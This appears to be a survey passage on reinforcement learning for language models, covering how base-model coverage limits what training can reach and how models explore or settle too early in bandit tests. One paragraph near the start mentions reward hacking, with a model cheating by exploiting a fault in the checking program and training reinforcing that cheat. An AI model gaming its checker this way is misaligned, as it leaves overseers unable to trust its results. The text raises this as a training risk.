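The formula counts groups rather than successful attempts, which explains why smaller groups did better in an experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. When they divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 4, performance rose sharply in nine of ten runs. When they divided the same number into groups of 256, it rose sharply in only one, although the models found the hammer about as often. Large groups often contain several winning attempts, and those after the first add little. A larger group therefore raises the chance of a success on one problem but can reduce the number of successful groups from a fixed number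 of attempts.

Repeating problems helped, because each presentation is a new group. All ten runs that used 400 problems eight times each took off, compared with one in ten that used each problem once. A larger budget also helped in the case that had seemed hopeless, where the switch occurred at a rate of one in 232 decisions. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs took off, and the formula had predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer still, the formula predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of taking off.

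By the same calculation, training can also reinforce rare unwanted behaviour that earns reward, such as exploiting a fault in the checking program. If a model cheats successfully in one response in a thousand, a run of 10,000 groups of eight responses will contain about 80 groups with a rewarded cheat.

The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for example, required two to three times as many. But across 13 recipes and 910 runs, the number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or of problems solved. The models had at most 85 million parameters, though, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on OLMo-3-7B because it did not play the game reliably enough.

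Ordinary language models show a similar pattern, though experimenters have less control over the prior. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of school mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% in the runs that succeeded. For copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve while others with the same settings succeeded. In general, the more problems a saved copy could solve within a given number of attempts, the more it could solve after reinforcement learning. Sampling more responses per problem did not change the final result.

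### What coverage limits

Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use it to prove a limit that holds for a large class of training algorithms. They measure it with the coverage coefficient,

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y,

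where π₀ is the base model and π* is the best policy available when training penalises distance from the base model. If C is 1,000, there is a response that the best policy gives 1,000 times as often as the base model does. C is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. Leaving the penalty aside, the best policy for the lock always opens it, so C is simply 1/p. That is 8 for the 90% prior, about a million for random play and 10^20 for the 10% prior.

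Foster and colleagues distinguish the data an algorithm needs, measured by the number of responses whose rewards it queries, from the computation it needs, measured by the number of responses it samples from a model. Coverage sets a minimum for the computation but not for the data.

The argument for the limit on computation starts with a case where a single hidden response earns the reward and the algorithm can obtain responses only by sampling from the base model or any updated version of it. An updated version is likely to produce the hidden response only if its weights already point almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of adjustable weights. The algorithm can either search through those directions or draw about C responses from the base model, and both take a lot of computation when coverage is poor. The bound has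 a ceiling that depends on the number of weights and the strength of the penalty, since a strong penalty stops the best policy from moving far from the base model.

An algorithm can sample a million responses but check only a few hundred. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws pairs of responses from the base model and obtains their rewards only if they differ in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of rewards it needs depends on how many features describe a response, not on C. This helps a lot when each reward requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's judgement. It helps much less in RLVR, where a program can usually check an answer with little compute and most of the compute goes to generating responses.

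The proof concerns a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, and it assumes that this layer can represent the best policy. The bound is for the worst case, so a particular task may be easier. For example, the proof's construction has only one prompt, but a real model might learn something from easy problems that makes the hidden response more likely.

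### How pretraining provides coverage

The coefficient C depends on the single worst response, so one neglected answer can make it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a more forgiving measure, the coverage profile:

Cov(N) = the probability that π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) is at least N,

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π, the distribution that produced the training data. It is the share of those responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a lower value is better. If Cov(100) is 3%, then 3% of the responses in the data are at least 100 times rarer in the model's output than they should be.

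Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. They do not prove this for GRPO, and write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Chen and colleagues' main result, the coverage principle, is that ordinary next-token training improves coverage even when cross-entropy, the usual measure of progress, looks poor. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose a response occurs once in 10,000 cases and never appears in the training data. If a model gives it a probability of zero, the model's cross-entropy is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Yet the model misses only 0.01% of cases. Cross-entropy over a whole response also tends to grow with the length of the text, while their main bound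 on the coverage profile does not depend directly on length.

Coverage can get worse even while cross-entropy keeps improving. This happened at some points during training in a test where models had to find paths through graphs, so the model with the best cross-entropy was not the best starting point for drawing many samples.

The theory assumes that the model can represent the training data's distribution exactly, and that this distribution already contains good responses to the task. If the data give a correct response 10% of the time, a model whose next-token training covers the data well will also cover the task reasonably well. This doesn't hold when the data contain almost no correct responses. The principle explains why pretraining on human text makes so many tasks learnable, but it doesn't guarantee this for tasks whose solutions nobody has written down.

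### The base model barrier

An average success rate can hide a group of problems on which the base model has almost no chance. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, describe this with the likelihood quantile. If we rank all problems from lowest to highest by the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, the likelihood quantile at 5% is the probability one-twentieth of the way up the list.

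Suppose the base model gives the correct response at least 1% of the time on 90 of 100 problems, and does no better than random tokens on the other ten. If a 10% error rate is acceptable, training can ignore the ten hard problems, and the relevant success rate is 1%. To get the error rate below 10%, training must solve some of the hard problems, where the success rate is 1/k^N for responses of N tokens and a vocabulary of k tokens. That is about one in a million for the 20-step lock with two actions, and practically zero for text.

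Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that where the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a form of policy gradient (the family of algorithms to which GRPO belongs) can make that response almost certain with a number of rewards roughly proportional to 1/α. In the worst case, reducing the overall error rate below that of the base model takes a number of rewards that grows exponentially with response length. No algorithm can avoid this limit, called the base model barrier, under the same conditions. Better pretraining isn't an easy way around it either, because in their setting any pretraining method with enough examples to raise the quantile above its floor could already have solved those problems directly.

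This bound limits the number of rewards, whereas the one Foster and colleagues proved limits computation. The difference comes from the assumptions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also study a model with fixed features and an adjustable linear layer, but they assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response. They also assume that some setting of the weights scores each correct next token above all alternatives by at least a fixed margin. The reward indicates only whether the whole response is right. Real problems usually have many acceptable responses, so p can be far higher than the probability of any single response.

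In a synthetic test by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu with 128-token responses, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12 for four of 32 types of prompt. After 4,000 training steps with a reward at the end of each response, those four types had not improved, while types with a higher starting probability had. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model had higher success rates at most quantiles, but the lowest quantiles were zero for both models. This is weaker evidence because they drew only 64 samples per problem, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 64 about half the time.

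The barrier disappears if the learner receives a reward after each token indicating whether the response is correct so far. The number of rewards then grows with N · k instead of k^N. In the lock, the reward would be a light that comes on after each right action. A learner that could keep its correct steps and retry the next one would need about two tries per step under random play, or 40 in total. Even with the 10% prior, it would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in total, instead of 10^20.

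### Raising the success rate

Few tasks come with a reliable reward for each step, but a developer can instead raise p before reinforcement learning begins. Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining, and the gains from reinforcement learning on competition problems became much larger. Using a model four times as large with the original data improved the score before reinforcement learning but hardly changed the gain.

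Hints raise p during training. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model first answers without help, and if every response fails, it revises its work with guidance. If K attempts are unaided and K′ are guided, with a success rate of s when guided, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K · (1 − s)^K′.

If each unaided attempt has a p = 0.5% chance of success, eight attempts contain at least one success 3.9% of the time. If four of the eight are guided by hints, and each guided attempt has an s = 20% chance of success, the figure rises to 60%. Hints help whenever s is greater than p, but the model must eventually succeed without them, so the method reduces the hints as the model improves.

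*Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model partway through a known solution. The model writes the rest and is trained only on the part it wrote. In the lock with the 10% prior, supplying the first 19 correct actions would let the model open it in one attempt out of ten. Once the model has learned the last action, one would supply only the first 18, and so on back to the start. Each stage needs about ten attempts to find the right action. The method adjusts how much of the solution it supplies, because the training signal is strongest when about half the responses are correct. It needs a reference solution for every problem.

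Foster and colleagues prove that returning to an earlier point in a response can help even without a reference solution. Their second algorithm samples many continuations from the same partial response, and the computation it needs depends on the worst ratio at any single step. In the lock with the 10% prior, that ratio is 10, compared with 10^20 for the whole sequence. But the result assumes that the value of a partial response is a simple function of known features. A learner has no such features in a lock that gives no sign of progress before the end, and it could not tell whether an earlier step was right by returning to it.

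A curriculum trains the model on easier problems first, and it works if what the model learns from them carries over to harder ones. The chest game provides good evidence that learning can carry over between problems. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch on the others. A zero success rate on one problem therefore does not rule out learning to solve it, as long as related problems produce enough successes.

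Several rounds of training can help in the same way, because p may rise before a run visibly takes off. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems it had not seen. Restarting lost this progress. Nine of ten models took off in one continuous run, but only three of ten did when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split the same total budget into eight fresh starts. More rounds do not by themselves avoid the bound on computation, which already allows an algorithm to sample from updated models. They help only if earlier rounds contain some success that makes later successes more likely.

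## Do language models explore a simple bandit?

A bandit is the simplest test of in-context exploration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and several later studies reuse their prompts or measures of failure. Their versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from June 2023, so the results don't describe current models.

### The five-arm test

The main task has five buttons. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four each do so with probability 0.4, so the gap between the best button and the next best is 0.2. An easier version has four buttons and a gap of 0.5.

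Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt in five ways:

- The story is about buttons in a room or about adverts on a website.
- The prompt is neutral or hints that a good player balances exploration and exploitation.
- The history lists every round or gives only the number of tries and the average reward for each arm.
- The model names one arm or gives a probability for each arm, from which the experimenters draw.
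- The model answers at once or first reasons in writing, which is called chain of thought.

This makes 32 prompts, and the experimenters also varied the temperature. Each round needs a new call to the model, so cost limited the number of runs. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs of 100 rounds with each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4, which was more expensive, played ten runs with each of ten combinations. It also played longer games with a few of its combinations, in 20 or 40 runs of 200 rounds and 20 runs of 500.

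### Getting stuck and never settling

Krishnamurthy and colleagues count a run as a suffix failure if the model never chooses the best arm in the second half. They use this measure to identify runs in which the model permanently stops choosing that arm.

In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps choosing all the arms about equally often and doesn't use what it has learned. The measure is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, multiplied by the number of arms. It equals 1 if the model chose every arm equally often and 0 if it never chose one of them. For a good learner it falls over time, because it stops trying poor arms.

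The table shows results for the five-arm task over 100 rounds. Rewards are scaled so that the expected score is 0 for always choosing a poor arm and 1 for always choosing the best one.

| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness of choices | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
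| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 60% | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with probabilities as answers | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and chain of thought | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The basic prompt uses the button story and a full list of rounds, with no hint and no reasoning. With it, GPT-4 got stuck about as often as the greedy rule and had suffix failures in more than 60% of 500-round runs. A summary alone did not help. GPT-4 then picked the arm with the highest average so far in 99% of rounds, almost exactly as the greedy rule does. Answering with probabilities removed the suffix failures, but GPT-4 then spread its choices too evenly and earned little.

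Only one of GPT-4's ten combinations avoided both problems. It used the button story, the hint, the summary and chain of thought at temperature 0, and its prompt ended by repeating the instruction to reason. Without that reminder, three of ten runs had suffix failures. In a longer test, with 40 runs of 200 rounds each, the successful prompt had suffix failures in 3% of runs. Replacing the summary with the full list of rounds raised that to 12%.

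GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4. Llama 2 had suffix failures in at least half of its runs with every button prompt. GPT-4 had none with any button prompt on the easier task, but there were only three runs per prompt, and even the greedy rule got stuck on that task only 19% of the time.

### Why reward can hide the failure

In the table, GPT-4 with the basic prompt has a higher median reward than UCB, although it got stuck in half its runs. If half the runs settle on the best arm at once and the other half settle on a poor one, they earn about 60 and 40 respectively over 100 rounds, for an average of 50. UCB earns about 51, because it spends many of its rounds testing the poor arms. Chance typically moves the total of a single run by about 5, so ten runs are too few to detect a difference of 1.

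The difference grows with the number of rounds. Over 500 rounds, the runs that settled at once still average 0.5 per round, or 250 in total. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports a total reward of about 282 for UCB in tests at the same gap. By then UCB has mostly stopped exploring, while the runs that settled on the worse arm keep losing 0.2 per round.

Suffix failures show up much earlier, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted them. Ten runs are enough for a rough conclusion. UCB gets stuck in 2% of runs, and the probability that a player with that rate would get stuck in five or more of ten runs is less than one in a million. GPT-4 with the basic prompt therefore does not explore as UCB does.

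Ten runs without a failure are much weaker evidence. A player that gets stuck in 26% of runs would still have ten clean runs about one time in 20. The comparison at 200 rounds is also less certain than it looks, because 3% and 12% of 40 runs are only one and five failures. If the summary made no difference, six failures would still split at least that unevenly by chance about one time in five. The experiments show that GPT-4 often failed, but they don't rank its prompts reliably.

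### Small open models

Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, still gets stuck on this kind of bandit. Gurjar and colleagues tested it in 20 runs of 500 rounds at each of several temperatures. It had suffix failures in 90% of runs at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and in 85% at temperature 1. The greedy rule, which never explores on purpose, had them in 47%. At temperature 1.5 the model had no suffix failures, but it chose the best arm in only 68% of rounds, versus 82% for UCB.

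Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *TextBandit*. They tested four small open models on slot machines whose results appear only in words, such as "you earned a token". In the two-machine version, one machine pays 30% of the time and the other 65%. The models answered without chain of thought in 500 runs of 25 rounds. Qwen3-4B reportedly chose the best machine 89.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling and 47.6% for UCB. The other three models chose it between 25% and 38% of the time.

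These figures do not fit the task as described. Choosing at random between two machines should find the better one half the time, but TextBandit reports 31.8%, which is closer to an average over games with two to five machines. It also reports that Qwen3-4B won 11,150 tokens in 12,500 rounds, but a machine that pays 65% of the time would give about 8,125. The better machine was always number 2, so a model that tends to answer "2" would score well without learning anything. TextBandit is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-4B explores.

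### Newer models on easy bandits

Newer models are much better at reading the results. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this skill separately from exploration. They gave each model a finished record in which all five arms had been tried equally often, and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to get worse as the record grew longer and the gap between the averages shrank. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, was right every time.

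GPT-4's failures may therefore have come partly from misreading long lists. But the greedy rule would also get a perfect score on this test, so the result does not show whether GPT-5 mini would go back to an arm it had rarely tried.

Some models matched UCB when they had to choose which arms to try. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and gave them a summary of the results. It measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, scoring 0.29 to 0.47.

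The main results used rewards without noise, however, so trying an arm once reveals its exact reward. A model can therefore pass this test without being able to identify when an average is still too uncertain to trust. The experiment also had only ten runs per condition.

Misleading names made even this easy task hard. Austin and colleagues named the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret stayed between 0.17 and 0.27, but it reached 0.56 in a clothing task where the names drew on general knowledge. The pretrained prior led the models away from the best arm, though a single try would have been enough to correct it.

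Newer models also do well with two arms when the gap between them is large. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets in 200 runs of 100 rounds per condition. When Planet X paid 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95–98% of rounds at temperature 0. They also nearly always started with X, which was the better planet in every run, so their high scores partly reflect this habit.

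The same researchers then set both planets to give a reward 25% of the time. At temperature 0, the models gave at least 80% of their choices to one planet in 90–97% of runs. This didn't lower their expected reward, because the planets were equally good. But it shows that a small early difference can settle the choice for the rest of the run, which reduces reward when the neglected arm is better. The models had to answer with a single token, so the test provides little evidence about models that reason first.

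### Smaller gaps and more options

A smaller gap brings the failures back. *Exploration with Foundation Models* had already found this for an older model:

 in this 2025 paper, GPT-4 with an explicit prompt to explore kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling on two arms when the gap was 0.4 or more.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%, a gap of 0.1. The prompt summarized each peer's record and included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Each model played 30 runs of 50 rounds.

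UCB mostly chose the better peer while still checking the other. All three language models used one peer for nearly all 50 questions in many runs, and this was often the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with a peer that was right only 10% of the time, even when the other was right 50% of the time.

A gap of 0.1 is hard for any learner to detect in 50 rounds. Even after 25 questions to each peer, the better one would be tied or behind more than a quarter of the time. Always choosing the worse peer loses only five correct answers on average. Choi and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of current models, but 30 short runs with three models can't support that claim. The models still clearly committed early, when they had so little evidence that they had good reason to keep checking.

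With many more options, newer models err by exploring either too much or too little. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory searching for the best of 160,000 protein variants. An agent gets 60 noisy measurements and can use each one to test a new variant or retest an earlier one. It then names one variant and is scored only on that variant's true quality. The models had no tools and ran with reasoning off or at a minimum.

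| Model | Share of measurements spent on repeats | Quality of final choice, artificial data | Quality of final choice, real protein GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

The shares of repeats are for the artificial data, and the best possible variant has a quality of 8.76 in both cases. The scripted rule tries small changes to its best variant so far and repeats some measurements. Every model did slightly worse than this rule on the artificial data. The differences were far larger on GB1, where DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different variants with its 60 measurements and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested 3.9. GPT-6.1 Sol scored above the rule there, but its lead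 is uncertain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on the artificial data. It found good variants about as well as the scripted rule did, but often chose its final variant after a single lucky measurement. The task differs from an ordinary bandit because rewards during the search do not count and similar variants tend to have similar quality. Still, the result shows that good scores on three arms do not carry over to a large space of options, at least when models can do only a little reasoning.

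### Comparisons with people

Reasoning helps models interpret evidence more than it helps them choose what to test. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately. A player has four buttons that light up red or green. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in some rounds, then says which button is different and is scored only on that answer.

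The 46 people who completed the test were right in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy. GPT-5 mini did about as well as people. To find out why players fell short, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right with the same button presses. If the perfect reasoner also falls short of the best strategy, that part of the gap must come from poor choices of what to press, and the rest of the player's gap comes from poor conclusions.

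Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people. Every model chose buttons less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. The best strategy is to keep pressing the button that currently seems most likely to be the odd one, so the models' weakness is in gathering useful evidence, not simply in trying too few buttons.

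Directed exploration means choosing an option because its payout is uncertain. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning raised models' directed exploration to human levels on bandits with fixed payouts. When the payouts changed over time, the models explored less effectively than people.

### Could a model just run UCB?

A current model can write UCB from memory, since the rule takes only a few lines of code. With a tool to run that code, it could play the five-arm task as well as UCB. One could therefore object that bandit tests mostly measure how well a model does statistics without running code.

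Some evidence supports the objection. Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B choose between a peer that was right 60% of the time and one that was right 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt contained the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. The model could act on scores that it could not reliably calculate itself.

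Code helps less when the problem is harder to put into numbers. Harris and Slivkins gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter for a task with two arms whose payouts depended on two numbers on a screen. GPT-4 did better with the interpreter than GPT-5.2 did without one, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and less than five minutes without the interpreter. In another task, where the payouts depended on a written description of a room, GPT-4o with the interpreter did worst of all the set-ups tested, and simple linear regression beat them all.

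Running UCB would show that an agent can recognise a bandit and apply the standard solution. That ability is enough to choose between five adverts, although a developer could do this without a language model. But it would not show that the agent explores well when nobody has listed the arms and counted the results. In the protein task, for example, plain UCB would start by trying each of the 160,000 variants once, so it would run out of its 60 measurements long before it used any results. The agent would have to use its prior to decide which variants are worth trying. None of these studies gave a current reasoning model a code tool and let it play a whole bandit, so they don't show how often such a model would choose to run UCB without being told.

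## Why do language models settle too early, and what corrects it?

Bandit tests show that many models stop exploring too soon, but not why. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

### Arms the model never tries

The models played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each. The arms were coloured buttons whose average rewards came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prompt listed all past choices and rewards, and the model reasoned briefly before each choice.

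With ten arms, the 2B model tried 40% of them, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. With twenty arms, the largest models tried 45%. Without written reasoning, all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the arms in the ten-arm game. The models tried almost all their new arms in the first ten rounds, and extending the game to 100 rounds did not make them start exploring again.

Schmied and colleagues use the term greediness for this tendency to favour the best arm among the few the model has tried. The best of ten such arms gives an average reward of 1.54 per round, but the best of four randomly chosen arms gives only 1.03. The 2B model would therefore lose about 0.5 per round even if it always picked the best arm it had tried. The larger models, which tried six or seven arms, would lose about 0.2.

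The result for twenty arms is harder to interpret, because it can be sensible to stop exploring early when few rounds remain to use what is learned. Trying each arm once takes 20 of the 50 rounds, and the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB in that test.

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Of twenty arms, Llama 3 tried at most 65% and Qwen2.5 at most 35%. The labels also affected how many arms a model tried. With numbers instead of colours, Gemma 2 27B tried almost 90% of ten arms.

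Austin and colleagues found that models explore much more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones. UCB would explore equally in both cases if the rewards differed only by a constant, because the same arm would still score highest. Austin and colleagues suggest that pretraining text leads models to expect rewards on a certain scale. A model might then settle for a positive reward that looks good enough, without any evidence about the other arms.

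### Copying the history

Small models also tend to repeat the most common action in the prompt, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. To measure it, they wrote short histories of random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave each arm.

The 2B model favoured the most frequent arm in 96% of cases, even though another arm had a better record each time. Choosing an arm that was both the most frequent and the best counted as greedy. The 27B model favoured the most frequent arm over a better one in only 14% of cases and mostly chose greedily.

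Pretraining is a plausible cause of settling too early. A model that predicts the next token often does well by continuing a pattern, so a long run of "blue" makes another "blue" likely, regardless of the reward it earned. In a real game the bias would reinforce itself, since each repeated choice adds another "blue" to the history.

### Writing down the rule and ignoring it

Schmied and colleagues then asked the 27B model to write out the UCB formula, calculate a score for every arm and act on the scores. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right arm.

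| | Chose the arm with the highest score | Chose the highest-scoring arm already tried | Chose another arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

In 58% of all decisions, the model calculated correctly but then made a greedy choice, which is about 64% of the decisions with a correct calculation. It followed its correct calculation only 24% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. Prompts with stronger wording, including hints to always try untried arms first, gave similar results.

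The test of "knowing" is lenient, however. UCB gives an untried arm an infinite score, and the middle column contains only decisions in which the model passed over such an arm. To calculate correctly in those cases, the model only had to note that infinite score. In the example that Schmied and colleagues print, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons in 11 rounds. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, which contradicts the infinite scores. In this example the error is in the written reasoning, and the action follows from it.

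### What reinforcement fine-tuning changed

Schmied and colleagues next trained the 2B and 9B models with PPO on their own reasoning, using the bandit's payouts as the reward. They trained on a pool of 512 bandits and tested on new ones.

During training, the 2B model's regret fell with 5, 10 and 20 arms. With 10 arms, the share of arms it tried dropped at first but ended 12 percentage points higher than before training. Frequency bias also weakened. When the history contained up to ten extra copies of an action, the model favoured the most frequent action in 35% of cases, down from 70%. The bias remained strong when there were many more copies.

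The benefit for the 9B model is less clear. The main text reports lower regret, but in one comparison in the appendix, the untrained model did better. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the trained model explored more and had too few rounds to make up for the reward it lost by exploring.

Longer reasoning made a large difference. The 2B model trained without written reasoning barely matched the untrained 2B model with reasoning. Limiting the model to 16 or 64 tokens per decision also gave poor results. Raising the usual limit from 256 to 512 tokens let the trained 2B model match the trained 9B model, but a 50-round game can then take about 25,000 tokens.

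The researchers also compared seven ways to encourage exploration on bandits with ten arms:

- **Trying every arm once at the start** gave the largest improvement. The models chose well once they had a result for each arm, so much of their trouble was in gathering evidence.
- **A bonus of 1 for each untried arm**, added to the reward during training, raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70% and brought regret closer to that of UCB.
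- **Epsilon-greedy**, with a random arm in 10% of rounds, helped only slightly. At that rate, random picks alone give a particular arm only a 39% chance of a trial in 50 rounds.
- **Self-consistency**, which samples 16 answers and takes the most common one, had mixed effects. A majority vote favours the model's usual choice, so there is little reason to expect it to correct a greedy habit.

The other three were a summary of the history, a request to reconsider the answer, and shuffled labels. Their effects were mixed too. Trying every arm once at the start is also impossible in a task with as many options as the protein search.

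### Giving the model the statistics

Other remedies differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to the model:

| Remedy | What the model receives | What remains for it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Number of tries and average reward for each arm | Judge how uncertain each average is, then choose |
| UCB statistics | Estimated value and exploration bonus for each arm | Add two numbers and pick the largest sum |
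| UCB examples | Records of choices made by UCB | Work out the rule and apply it |
| Sampling from a list | A request for many possible actions | Propose actions, while a formula makes the choice |
| Proposing candidates | A description of the task | Propose options, while UCB tests them |

In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) tested the first three on 16 bandit tasks and two film-recommendation tasks. In the film tasks, the best film depends on the user, so the prompt describes each user's tastes. Each player's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward.

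| Help given | Gemini 1.5 Flash, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history only | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summary | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| UCB statistics | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuning on UCB's choices, best format | 65.6 | – | 89.3 | – |
| UCB or its version for films | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

On ordinary bandits, the UCB statistics helped no more than a simple summary. They helped far more with films, where a simple average for each film would ignore the differences between users. Fine-tuning worked best in both cases and made Flash better than the larger Pro model. Five example games in the prompt helped Flash, but Pro did slightly worse on bandits with them than with a summary, perhaps because the examples disrupted its usual reasoning.

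Even with the statistics, Flash explored poorly. On tasks with rewards of 0 or 1, it chose the best arm in only 16.8% of 1,000 rounds, compared with 65.0% for UCB. This seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-7B's failures disappeared when a calculator supplied the scores. But Qwen2.5-7B was given a finished score for each of only two options, while Flash had to add the numbers itself for up to twenty arms.

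The benefits of fine-tuning also carried over to harder tasks. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Flash on easy games with five arms and tested it on hard games with twenty. Its win rate was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the model given a summary but no fine-tuning. All these win rates depend on which other players took part, so they do not measure how much reward a model loses relative to UCB.

### Letting the model propose and a formula choose

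DORA Explorer, the method that Gurjar and colleagues propose, needs no training. It asks the model for a list of possible actions, typically 20, and scores each action a by the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

score(a) = 0.8 · m(a) − 0.2 · v(a).

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the log-probabilities of the action's tokens, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 across the list. A high variance often indicates that part of the action is malformed. The method then draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λ · score(a)), so λ controls how random the choice between complete actions is, whereas temperature controls the randomness of each token. For example, two actions that score 0.7 and 0.5 are equally likely at λ = 0, but the first is about 3,000 times as likely at λ = 40.

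When λ rose from 0 to 40 over 500 rounds on the five-arm bandit, Llama-3.1 8B had no suffix failures in 20 runs. Its average regret was 28.7, compared with 34.6 for the best fixed temperature and 17.6 for UCB. But the designers chose the schedule, so the result does not show that the model can judge when it has explored enough.

In text adventure games, the model decides when to explore and sets λ. In the cooking game TextWorld, Llama-3.1 8B scored 50.2% with DORA, compared with 43.1% with the best of five prompting methods. With DORA, it repeated an action in the same situation 185 times, compared with more than 600 times with the prompting methods, partly because DORA removes actions the model has already used in that situation.

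The scores matter as well as the list, because choosing at random from the same kind of list gave worse results than ordinary prompting. But the scores come from the pretrained prior, so a useful action that the prior makes unlikely will still rank low. DORA also needs the model's token probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide.

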